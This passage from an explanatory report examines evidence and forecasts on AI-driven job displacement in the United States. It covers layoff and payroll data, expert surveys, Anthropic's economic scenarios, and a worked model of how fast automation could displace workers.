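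The totals are also small so far. If all 30,000 of Amazon's cuts had been in the United States, they would have equaled 0.14 percent of the country's 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025. Even when a layoff is really due to AI, AI may not be doing the work. A company may cut staff to pay for data centers or in anticipation of AI, as many executives did in the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

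Unemployment claims are a better source because they come from workers who lost their jobs rather than the companies that dismissed them. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses these claims to track AI-related job loss in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. In the national payroll records, by contrast, reduced hiring explains the whole gap. California has an unusual concentration of technology firms, so it may be ahead of other states or just different from them.

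### Data that would separate AI from its rivals

No American source gives economists a large sample of workers with their ages, occupations and employers' use of AI. The Current Population Survey records age and occupation but reaches too few people. The large government payroll surveys cover many more workers but don't record age and occupation together, and the Census Bureau's business survey asks firms about AI but not about individual staff. ADP has age, occupation and monthly payrolls, but it removes firms' names, so researchers can't look up which ones adopted AI. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) reviews the data the federal government already collects in light of the spread of AI at work.

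The most useful new data would link each firm's payroll, by age and occupation, to the dates on which it gave AI particular tasks. Economists could then see whether junior hiring fell after those dates, and whether it fell in the jobs that included those tasks or throughout the firm. A fall that began well before adoption would suggest another cause. Meng and Chen add that surveys should record hours of AI use for each occupation, because exposure scores are a poor measure of how much people use it.

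Even these data would not be conclusive, because the firms that adopt AI first are different from the rest. They may be growing faster, or in trouble and looking for savings. Their use of AI may also cause competitors to gain or lose customers, which would distort the comparison. To deal with the first problem, an AI company could offer a large discount on its agents to a random half of 2,000 similar employers, and researchers could follow hiring at all 2,000 for two years. Any lasting difference in junior hiring between the halves would be an effect of AI.

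Some of the explanations will also become easier to tell apart with time, even without new kinds of data. If interest rates were the main cause, hiring of young people in exposed occupations should recover as borrowing gets cheaper. If the pandemic hurt graduates' skills, later cohorts who missed less classroom time should do better. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as models improve, and should reach workers in their thirties in occupations where people hand over whole tasks to AI. In ADP's records up to June 2026, the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 was between 4 and 8 points in most versions of the estimate, and usually too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

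## How long displacement could take: forecasts and a worked calculation

Employment records up to late 2026 don't establish how much work AI has displaced, so forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do, how quickly employers will hand it over, and what will happen to the people who used to do it. Forecasters who agree about AI's abilities can therefore still make very different predictions about jobs.

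### What economists and AI experts expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy organizations, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow case, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate case, it could do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid case, it would outperform paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, and robots could help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the moderate case a 47 percent chance and the rapid case 14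 percent, which leaves 39 percent for the slow case.

Respondents also forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in 2025. Taking all possible paths of AI progress together, the median respondent in each group expected small declines that an aging population could explain. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, economists expected participation to fall to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline by 2050, or around ten million jobs, to AI.

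The general forecast may imply more than a small effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* mentions labor force participation of 58 percent, well below the 62.2 percent that the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2050. On those figures, rapid progress lowers the economists' forecast by only about three more percentage points. The economists also expected unemployment of about 6 percent in the rapid case, far below the 10 to 20 percent in Amodei's forecast.

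Economists were much less sure about the rapid case than these medians suggest. Their 80 percent range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 percent, at which most adults would neither have a job nor look for one, to 61 percent, at which little would change.

Participation also misses a lot of displacement. A claims clerk who loses a job to AI and becomes a care worker stays in the labor force, so the ten million includes only people who would leave it. Economists could expect AI to displace several times as many people and still give the same answer.

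Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came less from differing views on how fast AI would improve than from differing views on what very capable AI would do to the economy. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to bring the experts to agree. Some of the economists based their growth forecasts on the long delays with electricity, cars and personal computers. Those forecasts partly repeat the historical argument for the slow view, so they are not independent support for it.

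The rapid case also covers progress in both office work and robotics, and respondents had to choose the case that fitted best overall. AI could outperform every paralegal by 2030 while robots still struggled in most homes, so the 14 percent is probably lower than the chance respondents would have given to rapid progress in office work alone.

### Scenarios for the years to 2030

In the February 2026 speech, Barr described three possible futures without giving dates or probabilities. If adoption is gradual, some occupations disappear, but most workers have time to retrain. In a "jobless boom," AI agents replace many professional and service workers, layoffs soar and many people eventually leave the labor force. In the third, AI stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or money, and the main danger shifts from jobs to the financial system. Barr thought the evidence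 best fitted gradual adoption.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put numbers on a similar range in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the five economists, including McCrory, wrote for the Anthropic Institute. They divide workers into two groups. In their scenarios, AI directly affects only the cognitive group, which covers management, professional, sales and office jobs and makes up 62.4 percent of employment.

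| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Change in cognitive jobs from mid-2026 to 2030 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers in 2030 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
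| Unemployment among all workers in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the share of all work that AI does on its own by 2030, which is 2, 9 or 27 percent depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, the 27 percent equals about 43 percent of cognitive work, but cognitive jobs fall by only half as much. Employers keep more staff because cheaper output raises demand for the tasks people still do, and because cognitive pay ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

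Whether displaced workers end up unemployed or with lower pay depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24 percent if their wages hardly move. If wages adjust fully, unemployment is 2.6 percent, but cognitive pay falls more than 42 percent below its path without AI. The technology is the same in both cases, so the unemployment rate alone would be a poor measure of AI's effect.

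The scenarios also imply different speeds of diffusion. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10 percent of the work it could affect, and that this share follows a logistic curve. If the share reaches 20, 40 or 60 percent by the start of 2030, it would take about 19, 8.6 or 5.9 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The share of American workers who use AI at all is on pace to make the same rise in about 11 years. The extreme scenario, in which the share reaches 60 percent, therefore requires intensive use to spread nearly twice as fast as occasional use has.

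Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive jobs down 4.2 percent and unemployment at 4.6 percent.

The model leaves out robots and the feedback in which layoffs can reduce spending and cause more layoffs. That feedback could make unemployment worse in the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios, reports criticism from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible.

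According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their three scenarios the economy is following. In their model, nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the mild employment figures of 2026 fit all three.

### Forecasts with a smaller or larger share of work

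The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to take over much less work. Arnon estimates in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that generative AI could do work that earns 40 percent of American labor income. Employers would eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of that work, or about 9 percent of all labor income. AI automates the same share by 2030 in Anthropic's substantial scenario, but Arnon expects this to take decades.

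Arnon bases the pace of adoption on earlier technologies, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using by the end of the first decade. Arnon forecasts that AI's contribution to productivity growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035. The estimate that 23 percent of exposed work is worth automating comes from a 2024 study, so it predates the agents that now do whole assignments. If agents have made it worthwhile to automate half of the exposed work, the share of work eventually automated would be 20 percent instead of 9.

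In 2024 Acemoglu made a still lower estimate, that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He assumed that AI could affect only half as much work as Arnon assumed, mainly because he left out tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. His estimate covered the adoption he considered realistic in the near term, and it predates agents that do whole assignments. Korinek and colleagues still use it as a benchmark for their modest scenario, which raises output only slightly more than Acemoglu expected.

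Some AI researchers expect machines to take over all work. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, put that chance above 50 percent. Even on Erdil's slower timeline, most of today's 30-year-olds would still be of working age when machines could do every job. But a date for full automation is a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear before then, because weak links, the tasks machines still can't do, could keep people employed until the last few are automated.

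### How accurate earlier forecasts were

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compares forecasts from the past 18 months or so, including his own, with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
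| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
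| Effect on total employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most other people's. Forecasters were even further off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

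The forecasts were furthest off on what AI could do and closer on how much people used it. This supports raising estimates of AI's abilities by more than estimates of its adoption. The correct forecasts about employment deserve less credit, because almost everyone expected no large effect so soon. Forecasts for 2030 will be a much better test, because Amodei and the economists expect very different results.

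Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. Applying this rule to Suleyman's prediction that AI would automate most professional computer tasks within 12 to 18 months of February 2026 gives a date between February 2027 and August 2030. The rule comes mostly from predictions about what AI can do, so it is of little help in estimating when employers will act on those capabilities.

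Todd has argued since early 2025 that very powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so he has some reason to emphasize forecasts that were too slow. But he also notes that AI revenue may end 2026 below his own prediction of $225 billion. Others can easily check the test results and dates.

### How speed changes the number of jobs displaced each year

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, keeps the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only how quickly it arrives. In his model, AI eventually takes over a share A of all the work that people do. The share of all work that AI displaces in a year is

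A × k × a × (1 − a)

Here a is how far adoption has progressed toward its final level, from 0 to 1, and k is the steepness of the logistic curve. Displacement is fastest halfway through, when a × (1 − a) is one quarter, so its peak is

A × k / 4

The 10-to-90 time is about 4.39/k, so the peak is roughly 1.1 × A divided by that time. Halving the 10-to-90 time doubles the peak.

Levy Yeyati assumes that A is 35 percent, and also tries 25 and 45 percent. With A at 35 percent, k = 0.30 gives a 14.6-year transition that displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce a year at its peak, while k = 1 gives a 4.4-year transition that peaks at 8.8 percent a year. The table adds an A of 10 percent, close to Arnon's estimate, and two other speeds.

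| Share of work eventually automated | 4.4 years | 10 years | 14.6 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 35% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 45% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 1.6% |

Peak displacement depends on the speed of automation as much as on the amount. Automating 10 percent of work in 4.4 years displaces about as many people at the peak as automating 35 percent in 14.6 years.

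Of 159 million American payroll jobs, 2.6 percent is about 4.2 million and 8.8 percent is about 13.9 million. If employers made all the cuts through dismissals, layoffs and discharges would rise from their 2025 total of 21.2 million by about a fifth at the peak of the slower transition and about two thirds at the peak of the faster one. These layoffs would also do more harm than ordinary ones, because fewer employers would be hiring for the same work.

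Attrition could replace many of those dismissals. If all the displacement fell on cognitive jobs, the faster transition would remove 14 percent of them a year at its peak. That is less than the 18 percent an average bank or insurer would shrink in a year if it stopped hiring. Even a very fast transition could therefore happen mostly through reduced hiring, but new graduates would then find almost no openings in those occupations.

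### Why a faster transition pushes more people out of work for good

Levy Yeyati assumes that displaced workers have to retrain and that training programs, employers and advisers can handle only a limited number each year. Without a queue, a worker takes about nine and a half months on average to retrain and find a job. When workers arrive faster than they can be handled, they wait longer. New jobs also pay less for a while, because many retrained workers apply for them at once. More people then give up and take disability benefits or early retirement.

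In the slower transition, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force permanently, compared with 26 percent in the faster one, although AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in both. In an American labor force of about 170 million, the faster transition would raise the number who leave from about 4 million to about 14 million.

The 8 percent is an input to the model. Levy Yeyati chose the settings to match a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers, in which about 8 percent had left the labor force. People were surveyed only once, so some of those who had left may have returned to work later.

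The 26 percent is a model result that depends on how many people can retrain each year. Nobody has measured that number, so Levy Yeyati sets it at 2.6 percent of the workforce, equal to the peak of the slower transition. With half that capacity, 24 percent of displaced workers leave in the slower transition and 45 percent in the faster one, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

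The model also puts every displaced worker in this queue. In practice, workers who move to another department or find a similar job elsewhere never join it, and neither do graduates who were never hired. If employers displace work mainly by hiring less, the queue would be shorter than in the model, and young people would bear more of the harm.

### Dates for a fast, a middle and a slow transition

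Levy Yeyati's formula can also produce dates if we choose a starting point. The dates below illustrate what different speeds would mean and are not a forecast by Levy Yeyati or any other source.

The starting point is uncertain. Levy Yeyati begins with adoption at 10 percent of its final level, which would mean that AI had already taken over 3.5 percent of all work. Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 are much lower, implying that people used AI for 1.4 percent of all work. Their scenarios assume that AI does 50 to 90 percent of that on its own, or 0.7 to 1.3 percent of all work. The table gives a range for each date by starting from both 0.7 percent, which is 2 percent of the way to a final level of 35 percent, and Levy Yeyati's 3.5 percent. Starting from 1.3 percent instead of 0.7 would make the later date in each range about four years earlier in the slow case and two years earlier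 or less in the others.

| Transition | 10-to-90 time | Half of the displacement complete | 90 percent complete | Peak displacement a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.4 years | 2028 to 2030 | 2030 to 2032 | 8.8% of all work |
| Middle | 14.6 years | 2033 to 2039 | 2041 to 2046 | 2.6% |
| Slow | 30 years | 2041 to 2053 | 2056 to 2068 | 1.3% |

The fast case is a little quicker than the spread of AI use in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The middle case is somewhat slower than the spread of AI use among workers so far, to allow time for employers to reorganize. The slow case takes about as long as American factories took to switch to electric motors.

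The later dates in each range are probably more realistic. The earlier dates require AI to have displaced 3.5 percent of work by mid-2026, equal to about 5.6 million jobs. Meng and Chen calculated that a loss of up to about 3.9 million jobs could go undetected by the main American studies. A larger loss could have gone undetected only if new work had replaced much of what was lost.

Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030. From the lower starting point, AI displaces about 18 percent of all work by then in the fast case, about 2 percent in the middle case and about 1 percent in the slow case. In Anthropic's model, unemployment at the start of 2030 is 4.6 percent if AI has automated 9 percent of work and 11.9 percent if it has automated 27 percent. So even in the fast case, unemployment might not reach the 10 percent in Amodei's forecast by May 2030, unless a recession came at the same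 time or displaced workers had unusual trouble finding jobs.

Changing the 35 percent share of work that AI eventually does affects the number of jobs displaced much more than the dates. If AI eventually did all cognitive work, or 62.4 percent of the total, peak displacement in the middle case would rise from 2.6 to 4.7 percent a year, still far below the fast case. Todd's results are a reason to take the higher share seriously, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

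Displacement is unlikely to follow such a smooth curve. Employers might cut many jobs at once during a recession, or investment in AI might collapse, as in Barr's third future. The share of work that AI can do will also probably keep rising, and each increase would start a new wave of displacement before the previous one had finished.

Again from the lower starting point, AI would have displaced about 4.6 percent of all work by mid-2028 in the fast case, 1.3 percent in the middle case and 0.9 percent in the slow case. In the fast case that is equivalent to about 7 million jobs, which should be visible in national employment data. In the middle and slow cases it is equivalent to about 2 million and 1.5 million jobs, and telling those two cases apart would probably take until well into the 2030s.
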